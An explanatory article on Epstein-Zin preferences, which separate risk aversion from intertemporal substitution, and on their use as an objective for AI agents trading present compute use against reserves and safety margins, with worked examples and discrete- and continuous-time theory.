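# Epstein-Zin preferences as an objective for AI agents that trade present resource use against future safety margins

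## What do risk aversion and intertemporal substitution mean for an agent with a budget?

Epstein-Zin preferences are a way of ranking plans that unfold over time and have uncertain results. The standard objective in economics uses one parameter to set both how much a decision-maker dislikes gambles and how readily it moves spending between periods when the return on waiting changes. Epstein-Zin preferences use a separate parameter for each. The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed them in the 1980s so that the two attitudes could "be disentangled" (*Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, 1989), and macroeconomists and finance researchers now use them widely.

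An AI agent can face the same choice as the households and investors economists had in mind. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. It often has a limit on the resources it may use. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes one such limit. The developer sets a total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for the whole task, and the model receives a running countdown to pace its work. The total is advisory, but a separate hard cap limits each reply. If the total is clearly too small for the task, the model may decline it, narrow it or stop early.

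### The budget problem

Suppose an agent holds 100 units of compute. (The compute figures here and in the following examples are invented unless they come from a named study.) In each period the agent spends some units on its task and keeps the rest as a reserve. Nobody knows what the reserve will be worth later. The price of compute may rise, so that the same budget buys less processing. A later step may be harder than expected, or easier because the agent can reuse earlier results.

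Write W for the units the agent holds, c for the units it spends, and R for the work a kept unit will do next period, compared with a unit used now. Then

W(next period) = R × (W − c).

The reserve keeps its value if R is 1 and loses half of it if R is 0.5. The agent must choose c before it learns R. This is an investor's budget equation with compute in place of money, and it may not fit this agent well. Even for a trading program, *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that "the agent does not literally consume".

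*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem close to this one. It trains a small controller to choose between a short and a long spell of reasoning before each action. In the application and memory tests, an agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to twenty rounds. A short spell allowed 128 tokens and a long one 1,024, so eight full long spells would use up the budget. To estimate the benefit of a long spell, the researchers ran the task to its end from the same state with each option, then compared the final quality and total processing. On one set of 155 memory questions, the controller succeeded 81.3% of the time, against 74.8% for always reasoning long and 71.0% for always reasoning short. With a different memory system, always reasoning long did better than the controller, 83.9% against 81.3%. The controller's score adds a predicted gain in quality to a predicted saving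 in processing, then subtracts a penalty for using scarce budget. It has no term for how widely the outcome might vary around the prediction, which is where an attitude to risk would enter.

Agents also tend to underestimate how much budget they will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, stopped five models partway through tasks in four environments and asked how much more budget each would use. In all twenty model-environment pairs, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. No preference parameter corrects this, because an attitude to risk applies to the odds as the agent estimates them. An agent that underestimates its future needs may keep too little in reserve however risk-averse it is.

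### A reserve and a safety margin

Engineers build in slack to guard against known variation in loads and materials, and against mistakes in their theories, to which nobody can attach a probability. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes a safety factor, which is a ratio, from a safety margin, which is an added quantity. For example, a bridge with a safety factor of 2 should bear twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice, while a minimum distance between aircraft is a safety margin.

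A safety margin is spare budget, time or checking effort that lowers an AI agent's chance of a serious failure. A reserve is the unspent part of the budget, and it provides a safety margin only if more compute could avert the failure and the agent can still use it in time. For example, an agent halfway through moving a database is safer with 30 units left for an unexpected repair than with none.

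An objective that rewards an agent for hoarding compute could make it less safe, because the agent sometimes has to use compute to prevent a mistake. If it might delete the only copy of a file at step three, units saved for step ten won't help. Suppose a check uses 5 units and cuts the chance of a wrong deletion from 4% to 1%. Running it shrinks the reserve but increases the safety margin. Yan and colleagues give a milder case, in which an agent that reasons briefly puts a wrong entry in a calendar and needs two repairs, while longer reasoning gets the entry right the first time. Economists make a related distinction between self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection, which reduces its probability.

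### Attitudes to risk and to time

A utility function, u(c), assigns a number to each level of resource use c. More use gets a higher number, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. An agent "prefers" one plan to another only in the sense that its objective assigns the first plan a higher number.

Suppose an agent spends 50 units of its budget and keeps 50. The price of compute is equally likely to stay the same or double, so the reserve will do either 50 or 25 units of work, an average of 37.5. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as this gamble. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2005) points out that it measures the effect of risk directly, in the same units as the payoff. The certainty equivalent is 37.5 for an agent indifferent to risk and lower for a risk-averse one.

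Relative risk aversion, γ, governs how much less. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares rules for decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, defines it as the percentage fall in marginal utility (the worth of one more unit) for each 1% rise in resources. If γ is the same at every level of use, utility takes the power form

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with the logarithm of c standing in when γ is 1. The certainty equivalent is then the average of c^(1−γ), raised to the power 1/(1−γ). For the reserve worth 25 or 50, this gives 33.3 units when γ is 2 and 27.0 when γ is 10, barely above the worst case. Since γ concerns proportions, an agent with a budget a thousand times larger would make the same choices in percentage terms.

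Designers have begun to measure and set such attitudes. One scenario in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives an agent with a compute budget a choice between a steady allocation that guarantees a moderate result and a riskier one that has better expected performance but may exhaust the budget. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a written character for a model that treats its own money and compute as having steeply diminishing value. One version uses a different utility function, −exp(−αx), where x is a change in resources and α is a coefficient that a developer can reset. This function keeps risk aversion constant for absolute gains and losses, whereas γ keeps it constant for proportional ones.

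Two numbers describe an agent's attitude to time. The first is the discount factor, β, which is the weight on the next period relative to this one. If an agent uses the same amount in both periods and β is 0.95, it gives up one unit now only if it gets at least about 1.05 units later. In continuous time, the discount rate δ replaces β, with β = e^(−δ) over one period.

The other number is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. It measures how readily an agent shifts use between periods when the return to waiting changes, with no risk involved. Suppose there are two periods, no discounting, and a known R of 1.5, so that each kept unit will do the work of one and a half. When ψ is constant, the best plan sets

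(use next period)/(use now) = (βR)^ψ.

An agent with ψ = 2 spends 40 units and keeps 60, which do 90 units of work in the second period. An agent with ψ = 0.1 spends 59 and keeps 41, which do about 61. The second agent keeps its use nearly level across the two periods, and it needs to save fewer units because each saved unit now does more work.

A designer could want an agent to spend its budget evenly or unevenly for reasons unrelated to risk. A program that monitors a network needs about the same compute every hour, which calls for a low ψ. A high ψ suits a program that has a month to search an archive, because it can work on whichever nights compute is cheapest. The owner of either program might want it to be very careful with a budget that nobody will top up.

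### Why the standard objective ties the two together

The standard objective is time-additive utility, the expected discounted sum of each period's utility:

E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …],

where E means the probability-weighted average. It is a compact formula. As Backus and colleagues observe, all behaviour under it depends on the discount factor, the probabilities and the function u.

Put the power function into it and remove all risk. Giving up a small unit now costs c₀^(−γ) in utility. The R units it yields next period add βR × c₁^(−γ). At the best plan the cost equals the gain, since otherwise the agent could improve the plan by moving a little more one way or the other. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

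c₁/c₀ = (βR)^(1/γ).

This is the earlier rule for the best plan, with 1/γ in place of ψ. So ψ = 1/γ, and a designer who chooses γ to make the agent cautious about gambles also determines how it paces its work when nothing is uncertain.

The reason is that one curved function determines both risk aversion and willingness to substitute between periods. The formula adds utilities across possible outcomes and across periods, so a lean outcome and a lean period count against a plan in the same way. If an agent with γ = 10 and no discounting faces a guaranteed schedule of 25 units in one period and 50 in the next, instead of a gamble between the two amounts, it finds the schedule as good as 27 units in each period. It would therefore accept a total of 54 units instead of 75 to avoid unevenness that it knew about in advance.

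### What the tie costs

The same thing happens at the margin. Suppose γ is 10, there is no risk or discounting, and the agent will use 10% more next period than now. The marginal value of a unit is proportional to c^(−10), where c is the amount used that period, so one unit now is worth 1.1^10, or about 2.6, units next period. The agent would therefore refuse to give up one unit now for two next period.

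The table gives the consequences of four choices of γ under time-additive utility without discounting.

| γ | ψ that follows | Sure amount as good as a reserve worth 25 or 50 | Units kept out of 100 when each will do 1.5 units of work | Units next period worth one now, when use is due to rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 36.4 | 60 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.4 | 50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 45 | 1.21 |
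| 10 | 0.1 | 27.0 | 41 | 2.59 |

The owner of the archive-searching program might want an agent that values the risky reserve at 27 units and also keeps 60 units when waiting brings a high return, but no row in the table has both.

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, used twentieth-century US data to estimate how much planned consumption growth responds to expected interest rates, and concluded that the elasticity was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero. Under time-additive utility, γ is the reciprocal of this elasticity, so it would be at least about 10 and perhaps close to infinite, which is inconsistent with the risks that people willingly take. Hall therefore drew no conclusion about risk aversion from the estimate. Inferring an AI agent's attitude to risk from how evenly it uses its budget over time would rely on the same doubtful link.

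Between 1889 and 1978, US shares returned about six percentage points a year more than safe assets, which paid around 0.75%. Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, explains that the time-additive model can match that gap with a γ of around 40 or 50, but then predicts an extremely high safe rate. People who expect to be richer next year, and who resist uneven consumption that strongly, would save only for an enormous return. This is the same effect as in the 2.6-for-one exchange, applied to a whole economy. Weil calls the restriction that ties risk aversion to intertemporal substitution "devoid of any theoretical rationale". But even after he lifted it, the gap in returns still required implausible risk aversion, and it became hard to explain why the safe rate was so low.

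The nearest case to an agent's choice about safety is Harold Zuercher's management of a bus fleet. For each engine, he decided whether to pay a known sum to replace it or keep it and face higher maintenance costs. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) fitted his record with a model that allows separate attitudes to risk and to substitution over time, and statistically rejected the time-additive version. The time-additive version overstated the risk-aversion parameter and understated maintenance costs. It also put the certainty equivalent of the uncertain monthly payoff at $61.60, compared with $120 in the more general model. This evidence helps describe one manager's choices but doesn't settle which preferences a designer should choose for a machine.

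Some proposals for AI already separate attitudes to uncertainty from attitudes to time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which would have an AI system protect people's power to pursue their goals, has separate parameters for aversion to inequality over time, discounting and aversion to uncertainty. Should the designer of an agent with a budget also be able to set risk aversion (γ) and intertemporal substitution (ψ) separately? If so, is the Epstein-Zin formula, which combines present use with the certainty equivalent of the plan's value next period, a good way to do it?

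## How do Epstein-Zin preferences set the two apart?

Time-additive utility uses one curved function for both attitudes, while Epstein-Zin preferences value a plan in two steps, repeated each period. The agent first reduces its uncertain future to a single sure amount, then weighs that amount against what it uses now. Risk aversion (γ) affects only the first step, and intertemporal substitution (ψ) affects only the second.

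### From dated lotteries to a formula

The idea came out of work on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss, made either today or next month, decides whether an agent will have 50 or 25 units of compute next month. The amounts and probabilities are the same either way, so an objective that depends only on final payoffs and their probabilities must assign both cases the same value. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, dropped that requirement. They worked with temporal lotteries, which are trees of chances where each branch leads to an amount to use now and a further lottery for the next period. From a set of axioms, they derived a rule in which the value of a plan at any point depends on present use and the expected value one period later. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, then applied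 the rule to sequences of decisions with a fixed end.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if present value is a linear function of expected future value. Kreps and Porteus allowed the function to curve, which leaves room for a second parameter. Epstein and Zin extended the approach to plans without a last period and to several kinds of certainty equivalent. In *Nonexpected Utility in Macroeconomics*, Weil (1990) studied a version with constant elasticities called "generalized isoelastic utility".

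The labels vary. Backus and colleagues call the version with a power-function certainty equivalent "Kreps-Porteus" and use "Epstein-Zin" for the wider class. Most later work, including Sargent and Stachurski's textbook for economists, *Dynamic Programming* (2024), uses "Epstein-Zin" for the power-function version.

### The two steps

Write c_t for the agent's use in period t, and V_t for the value in period t of the whole plan from then on. Next period's value, V_{t+1}, depends on events the agent cannot foresee. The first step replaces it with a certainty equivalent:

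CE_t = (E_t[V_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)),

where E_t is the average given what the agent knows in period t. This is the power formula already used for the reserve worth 25 or 50, now applied to the value of a whole plan. The second step combines the result with present use, through a function called the aggregator:

V_t = [(1−β)c_t^(1−1/ψ) + β CE_t^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

The aggregator is a kind of weighted average, with weights 1−β and β. A low ψ pulls it towards the smaller of the two amounts, so one lean period greatly lowers the plan's value. If an agent is certain to use the same amount in every period, V equals that amount. V is therefore measured in units of use per period, and a plan with a value of 80 is as good as a certain 80 units in every period.

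Suppose an agent has a reserve of 100 units, and by next period the reserve will do either 120 or 90 units of work with equal probability, for an average of 105. Its certainty equivalent is about 102.9 when γ is 2 and 96.4 when γ is 10. The agent with γ = 10 is more cautious and would swap the reserve for a guaranteed 97 units, even though the reserve's average is higher than the 100 units it started with.

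Suppose the agent uses 60 units this period, spends the whole reserve next period and then stops. With two periods and no discounting, each period gets a weight of one half. The table gives the value of this plan for four settings and, for comparison, the value of a plan in which the reserve is certain to yield 105 units of work.

| ψ | γ | Value when the reserve does 105 for certain | Value when it does 120 or 90 |
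|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 76.4 | 74.0 |

Raising γ lowers the value of the risky plan and leaves the riskless one where it was. Every risk-free trade between periods also stays the same. When nothing is uncertain, one unit now is worth

(1/β) × (c_{t+1}/c_t)^(1/ψ)

units next period, and γ does not appear. Suppose again that there is no discounting and that use will rise by 10%. An agent with γ = 10 and ψ = 2 needs about 1.05 units next period to give up one now. Under time-additive utility, an agent with the same γ needed 2.59.

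The owner of the archive-searching program can therefore set γ to 10 and ψ to 2, so that the program is cautious about a risky reserve and also saves heavily when the return on waiting is high. Time-additive utility ruled out this combination.

### Three special cases

When γ = 1/ψ, the exponents in the two steps match. Raising both sides of the formula to the power 1−γ gives

V_t^(1−γ) = (1−β)c_t^(1−γ) + β E_t[V_{t+1}^(1−γ)].

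Substituting the same expression for V_{t+1}, then for V_{t+2} and so on, gives the expected discounted sum of c^(1−γ). That is time-additive utility, so the standard objective belongs to the Epstein-Zin family. The table row with ψ = 0.5 and γ = 2 is an example. γ = 1/ψ is also the only case in which the agent never cares when it learns an outcome.

When ψ = 1, the exponent 1−1/ψ is zero, so the formula takes its limiting form, V_t = c_t^(1−β) × CE_t^β. *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* shows that an investor with this elasticity chooses how much to spend without regard to future conditions. Although ψ = 1 simplifies the algebra, it is therefore a poor default for an agent whose reserve should respond to those conditions.

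When γ = 1, the certainty equivalent is the geometric average, which is 103.9 units for the reserve worth 120 or 90. The agent's preferences are then time-additive only if ψ is also 1.

### What exactly comes apart

Two agents with the same β and ψ rank all riskless plans the same way, though they may rank risky plans differently if their γ differs. The certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount for any γ, so γ drops out at every step when there is no risk.

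The separation is less clean in the other direction, since two agents with the same γ but different ψ can disagree about a gamble. This is because γ applies to V, the value of the remaining plan, and not directly to the use of compute in any one period. Kubler and colleagues note this about both the Epstein-Zin and Weil formulas.

The difference can be large. Suppose γ is 10, ψ is 2 and β is 0.95. If a gamble sets the agent's use at 120 or 90 in every period from the next one on, its certainty equivalent is 96.4. If the gamble affects next period only, and the agent will certainly use 100 in each period after that, the certainty equivalent is 103.9, about what it would be for an agent with a γ of 1. For a small gamble confined to one period, the agent's effective relative risk aversion is

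(1−s)/ψ + sγ,

where s is that period's share in the value of the plan, here about 0.05. A time-additive agent with γ = 10 would put both gambles at 96.4.

Setting both γ and ψ high makes an agent averse to lasting losses but fairly tolerant of temporary ones. A loss from the reserve generally counts as lasting because it lowers what the agent can do in every later period, while a single bad hour that leaves the reserve intact counts as temporary.

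Sargent and Stachurski give an example of the same contrast. A new employee chooses between one coin toss on the first day, which fixes pay at either $10,000 or $1 a day for life, and a new toss every day for that day's pay. Under time-additive utility the employee must be indifferent, whatever the function u, because each day's odds are the same in both arrangements and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Under the Epstein-Zin formula with γ = 2, ψ = 2 and a daily β of 0.95, the single toss is worth about $2 a day for certain and the daily tosses about $2,170.

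Kubler and colleagues apply a stricter standard and find that Epstein-Zin preferences don't completely separate risk aversion (γ) from intertemporal substitution (ψ), because the two parameters together also determine the agent's attitude toward learning outcomes early.

### Plans that the agent will carry out

An agent on a long task makes a plan at the start and revisits it after each result. Its objective is dynamically consistent if the plan that ranked highest at the start still ranks highest at later steps. Epstein-Zin preferences have this property because V_t depends on the future only through V_{t+1}, and rises whenever V_{t+1} rises on any branch that might occur. A change that improves one branch without affecting the others would therefore have raised the plan's value at the start, and the agent would already have included it.

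Backus and colleagues warn that another "seemingly natural combination" of time and risk produces inconsistent choices unless it reduces to time-additive utility. A rule that Selden and Stux proposed in 1978 has this problem. It first takes the certainty equivalent of use at each date, as seen from today, and then combines the dates.

Suppose γ is 10, ψ is 2 and there is no discounting. An agent is about to learn whether a job is easy or hard, with equal chances. If the job is easy, it will use 40 units in the next period and 90 in the one after. If the job is hard, it can use 60 and then 60, or 45 and then 70. Under the date-by-date rule, planning to use 60 and 60 gives certainty equivalents of 43.1 for the nearer date and 64.6 for the later one, which combine to 53.3. Planning to use 45 and 70 gives 41.8 and 74.8, which combine to 57.1. The agent therefore plans on 45 and 70, because at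 the later date it would use less if the job is hard than if it is easy.

Then the job turns out to be hard. The easy branch no longer matters, and 45 followed by 70 is worth 56.8, less than the 60 from the level schedule, so the agent abandons its plan. An Epstein-Zin agent compares these two values from the start and plans on the level schedule.

Kubler and colleagues still defend the date-by-date rule because it separates time from risk completely and makes the agent indifferent to when it gets news. For an investor with constant γ and ψ, they show that the rule is consistent exactly when the certainty-equivalent return on each period's best portfolio does not depend on what has happened before. When that condition fails, the welfare loss from inconsistency can be small. In a market calibrated to earlier research, with γ at 10, the loss was about 1% for ψ between 0.5 and 0.75, and about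 4% for ψ of 1.5.

Those figures weaken the claim that an investor needs the Epstein-Zin formula to avoid serious inconsistency. The case for the formula may be stronger for an AI agent whose principal (the person or organisation it acts for) approves a plan before work begins, because the principal needs the plan to be a good forecast of what the agent will do.

Consistency also makes the best plan easier to find. In *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, Ren and Stachurski (2020) studied a general decision problem in which an Epstein-Zin agent chooses an action in each state. They assumed that γ exceeds 1/ψ, that resource use is always positive and stays within fixed limits, and that the options in each state form a closed and bounded set that changes smoothly from state to state. Under these and some technical conditions, exactly one function, the value function, gives the highest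 attainable value in each state, and at least one best policy exists. A policy is best if and only if it always picks an action that maximises the one-step-ahead formula. A computer can find the value function by starting from a guess and applying the one-step calculation repeatedly.

The assumption of positive use matters for software that sometimes sits idle. When ψ is 1 or less, a single period of zero use reduces the whole plan's value to zero. A designer would have to define use so that it stays above zero even in idle periods.

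### When the formula has exactly one answer

If a task has a known last step, the agent can assign a value to that step and work backwards. In a program that runs indefinitely, V_t depends on V_{t+1}, which depends on V_{t+2}, and so on without end. An equation that defines value this way may have no solution. Sargent and Stachurski give the example v = v + 1, which no number satisfies. An equation with several solutions is also a problem, because they may rank plans differently.

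Sargent and Stachurski prove that the Epstein-Zin formula has exactly one positive solution when β is below 1, the world has finitely many states, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and resource use is positive in every state. Iterating from any positive guess converges to this solution. Their proof uses the fact that, after a change of variable, the formula's output always rises with the guess and curves in only one direction, which is enough to guarantee a single solution. The usual proof for time-additive utility shows that each iteration brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion, but this can fail for Epstein-Zin preferences because small differences between guesses near zero may grow.

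With finitely many states, use cannot grow or shrink for ever. For plans in which it can, Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, found an exact test. Let M be the long-run growth factor of use after an adjustment for risk. To calculate it, take the certainty equivalent of use many periods ahead, relative to use now, and express it as growth per period. If the conditions that drive growth stay within a closed and bounded range, a unique solution exists if and only if

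β × M^(1−1/ψ) < 1.

If the test fails, there is no finite positive solution at all.

Raising γ alone can turn a well-defined objective into one with no solution, even when use grows on average. Suppose an agent's use is multiplied each period by 1.2 or 0.9, with equal chances and independently of the past, so that it grows by 5% a period on average. M is then 1.029 when γ is 2 and 0.964 when γ is 10. With β at 0.95 and ψ at 0.25, the left side of the test is 0.87 for the less risk-averse agent and 1.06 for the more risk-averse one, so only the first agent's objective has a solution.

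Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, extend the theory to cases where growth in a single period has no upper limit, such as when shocks follow a bell curve. Their conditions depend on ψ. If ψ is below 1, resource use must not grow too slowly, because lean periods weigh heavily. If ψ is above 1, it must not grow too fast, because rich periods can make up for lean ones.

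They checked a two-state model of US consumption growth that Weil had used, with β at 0.95. A unique solution exists for every γ up to 10 and every ψ from 0.1 upwards, except values of exactly 1, which need separate treatment. At extreme parameter values, however, small changes in growth can eliminate the solution. With γ at 10, cutting the growth factor in both states by 3% leaves no solution for ψ below about 0.2, and raising it by 5% leaves none for ψ above about 9.7.

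The uniqueness results also consider only values that stay in proportion to use. Montrucchio and Stanca show that without this restriction, even an agent that uses exactly one unit in every period, with no risk, has more than one solution to its formula. The sensible one is V = 1 in every period. But if ψ is 2 and β is 0.95, a value of 4 today also satisfies the equation, provided that the value is 4.21 next period and keeps rising without limit. That solution depends on ever greater future value that never turns into use. Under the conditions of the uniqueness results, repeated calculation from any starting guess in proportion to use leads to the sensible solution.

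## How does the separation work in continuous time?

The formula so far uses discrete time steps. As the steps shrink towards zero, some planning problems have one-line solutions that show where risk aversion (γ) and intertemporal substitution (ψ) each have an effect. Duffie and Epstein developed this continuous-time version in 1992 and named it stochastic differential utility.

### From steps to a flow

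Let c_t now be a rate of use, such as units of compute per year. The value of a plan at time t is

V_t = E_t ∫ f(c_s, V_s) ds,

where the integral adds up contributions from every later moment s. The aggregator, f, sets the size of each contribution. It depends on use at that moment and also on V_s, the value of the rest of the plan, so the equation defines value partly in terms of itself, as the discrete formula does.

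V has a different scale in continuous time. The discrete formula measured a plan by J, the constant rate of use that would be just as good. The continuous-time formula uses V = J^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which ranks plans in the same order and turns the certainty equivalent into a plain average of V. When γ is above 1, V is negative, and better plans have values closer to zero.

The Epstein-Zin aggregator is

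f(c, V) = δ × c^(1−1/ψ)/(1−1/ψ) × ((1−γ)V)^(1−1/θ) − δθV,

with θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ). It follows from the discrete formula if one takes a period of length Δ, sets β = e^(−δΔ) and keeps only the terms proportional to Δ. The fraction is the utility of present use, and ψ alone determines its curve. The next factor converts that utility to the scale of V. The last term does the discounting. Rewriting the aggregator with J makes it easier to interpret:

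f = δθV × [(c/J)^(1−1/ψ) − 1].

The aggregator is zero when the agent uses exactly J, positive when the agent uses more and negative when it uses less. Using more than J leaves less for the future, so V falls on average.

When γ = 1/ψ, θ is 1 and the middle factor disappears. The aggregator becomes δ[u(c) − V], where u is again the power utility function, and the solution is

V_t = E_t ∫ δe^(−δ(s−t)) u(c_s) ds.

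This is discounted utility, the continuous-time form of the standard objective.

Since γ appears in several places in f, the separation is hard to see. It is clearer in Duffie and Epstein's original form, which Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm*, summarise. That form has a separate term for unpredictable movements in value. For Epstein-Zin preferences, on the scale of J, it gives

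expected growth rate of J = −δ/(1−1/ψ) × [(c/J)^(1−1/ψ) − 1] + ½γs²,

where s is the volatility of J, the standard deviation of its proportional changes over a year. The first term contains ψ and δ, and γ appears only in the second. If s is 15%, the agent needs an extra 2.25% of growth a year to make up for the risk when γ is 2, and 11.25% when γ is 10.

### Dividing a budget between a safe and a risky use

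Suppose a program runs indefinitely on a budget W. It can hold prepaid credits that gain value at a steady rate r, or compute capacity whose resale value rises at an average rate μ with volatility σ. The resale value changes continuously, without jumps. The agent chooses its spending rate, c, and the share of the budget held in compute capacity, π.

Let U(W) be the highest value the agent can reach with a budget of W. At the best choices, the contribution from present use exactly offsets the expected change in U as the budget moves. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, the continuous-time version of working backwards one step at a time:

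0 = max over c and π of { f(c, U) + [rW + π(μ−r)W − c]U′ + ½π²σ²W²U″ }.

U′ is the value of one more unit of budget, and U″ measures how quickly that value declines as the budget grows.

Doubling the budget doubles what every plan can deliver, so J must be a fixed multiple of W, say aW. Write x for the fraction of the budget spent per year, c/W. Dividing the equation by WU′ gives

0 = max over x and π of { δ/(1−1/ψ) × [(x/a)^(1−1/ψ) − 1] − x + r + π(μ−r) − ½γπ²σ² }.

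The terms with π do not contain ψ, and the terms with x do not contain γ. The agent therefore picks π to make π(μ−r) − ½γπ²σ² as large as possible, which gives a risky share of

(μ−r)/(γσ²).

With that share, the whole budget earns a return, after the charge for risk, of

q = r + (μ−r)²/(2γσ²).

At the best x, spending slightly more adds as much as it costs, which requires δ(x/a)^(1−1/ψ) = x. Substituting this into the equation eliminates a and leaves a spending rate of

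δψ + (1−ψ)q = δψ + (1−ψ)(r + (μ−r)²/(2γσ²)).

In *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. I*, Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022) reach the same two rules by comparing plans that keep both fractions constant.

The table uses invented figures: r is 2%, μ−r is 6%, σ is 20% and δ is 4%, all per year.

| γ | ψ | Risky share | Return after the charge for risk | Spending rate | θ |
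|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 4.25% | 4.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 15% | 2.45% | 3.2% | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 4.25% | 3.9% | −3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15% | 2.45% | 4.8% | −27 |

ψ is absent from the risky share, so a designer can change how the program paces its work without changing how much of the budget it puts at risk. But γ does affect the spending rate. A more risk-averse agent gets less out of its reserve after the charge for risk, and that changes how much it should spend now. It spends less when ψ is 0.5 and more when ψ is 1.5, and at ψ = 1 its spending rate is δ whatever the risk.

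The calculated spending rate must also be positive. If δ were 1%, the rate for an agent with γ = 2 and ψ = 1.5 would be −0.6%. Spending more slowly could then raise the plan's value without limit, so no plan would be best.

### Limits and changing conditions

With these figures, any γ below 1.5 gives a risky share above 100%, which requires borrowing, and a principal would probably forbid that. *Optimal Consumption-Investment with Epstein-Zin Utility under Leverage Constraint* (Tian, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds a cap on the risky holding, for γ below 1 and θ between 0 and 1. If the cap is a fixed fraction of the budget and lower than the share the agent would otherwise choose, the agent always stays at the cap. If the cap is a fixed amount, it binds only once the budget passes a certain size. Below that size, the best share depends on the curvature of the value function at the current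 budget, which ψ generally affects, so the simple formula for the share no longer applies.

A proportional cap may lower the risk-adjusted return only slightly. In the example with γ = 2, limiting the risky share to 50% instead of 75% lowers it from 4.25% to 4%.

A minimum rate of use can matter much more. Tian, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Comfortable Consumption under Epstein-Zin utility*, require the agent to spend at least an amount *a* per year. The budget must then be at least *a*/*r*, because only the safe holding can guarantee the payments. If the budget is exactly *a*/*r*, the agent must put everything in the safe holding and spend *a* per year.

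Suppose a network monitor holds 100 units at r = 2% and must never use fewer than 2 units a year. It has no choice to make, so its γ and ψ have no effect. With a minimum of 1.5 units, it needs only 75 units to guarantee the minimum and can take some risk with the rest, but no closed-form rule gives its best plan. A designer who wants guaranteed monitoring would do better to impose the minimum directly than to raise γ and hope that the program keeps enough in reserve.

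The formula for the share also requires r, μ and σ to be constant. If they vary, the agent may want a holding that pays off when later investment opportunities are poor. This hedge depends on how the value function responds to these changes, so ψ can influence the risky share.

Two papers solve such problems for agents that cannot fully hedge the changes. Bayraktar and Lawless (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Consumption*, cover θ between 0 and 1. They compare ordinary bell-curve variation in expected returns with fat-tailed variation, where extreme conditions are more common. With fat tails, the best spending rate follows a different curve as conditions change, convex at first and then concave. Tai (2026), in *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein–Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon*, also covers θ above 1 and computes plans for changing volatility, interest rates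 and rewards for risk. The numerical errors were small in cases with exact solutions.

### When a plan has one value, many or none

The derivation above assumed that each plan has a value, which is uncertain over an infinite horizon, as in discrete time. f can also be so sensitive to small changes in V that the usual proofs of existence and uniqueness fail. Researchers often add a transversality condition, which requires the discounted value of the distant future to shrink to zero. Herdegen and colleagues show, even for time-additive utility, that too low a discount rate in this condition can exclude the best plan, while too high a rate can admit plans whose value rests on ever-growing expectations.

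Whether a plan has exactly one value depends on θ. At θ = 1, preferences are time-additive and each plan's value is an ordinary discounted sum. For θ between 0 and 1, Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022), in *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. II*, proved that every plan has exactly one value, if infinite values are allowed, and that no affordable plan does better than keeping to the two constant fractions. But this range is narrow. When γ is above 1, ψ must be below 1/γ, so an agent with γ = 10 would need a ψ below 0.1.

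For θ above 1, as with γ = 10 and ψ = 0.5, the equation has more than one solution. *Proper solutions for Epstein–Zin Stochastic Differential Utility* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2021) shows that some solutions ignore everything the agent uses after an arbitrary date. The cause is the factor ((1−γ)V)^(1−1/θ), which multiplies the utility of present use. If V is zero, this factor is zero, so later use adds nothing and V stays at zero.

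Suppose an agent will use one unit a year forever, with no risk and δ at 4%. Its plan should be worth J = 1. A solution that ignores everything after year ten gives J = 3.03. Choosing the highest solution would be worse still, because when γ is above 1 the highest possible V is zero, and every plan would receive that value.

Herdegen and colleagues therefore call a solution "proper" only if V is nonzero whenever the plan still has use ahead of it. This rules out the solutions that ignore all use after some date. They prove that a proper solution exists for a very wide class of plans and is unique for a somewhat smaller class. Among affordable plans with a unique proper solution, the constant fractions derived above are best. This result is less complete than the one for θ between 0 and 1 because it does not assign a value to every plan. Tai extends it to changing conditions, but with extra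 restrictions on the competing plans when γ is above 1.

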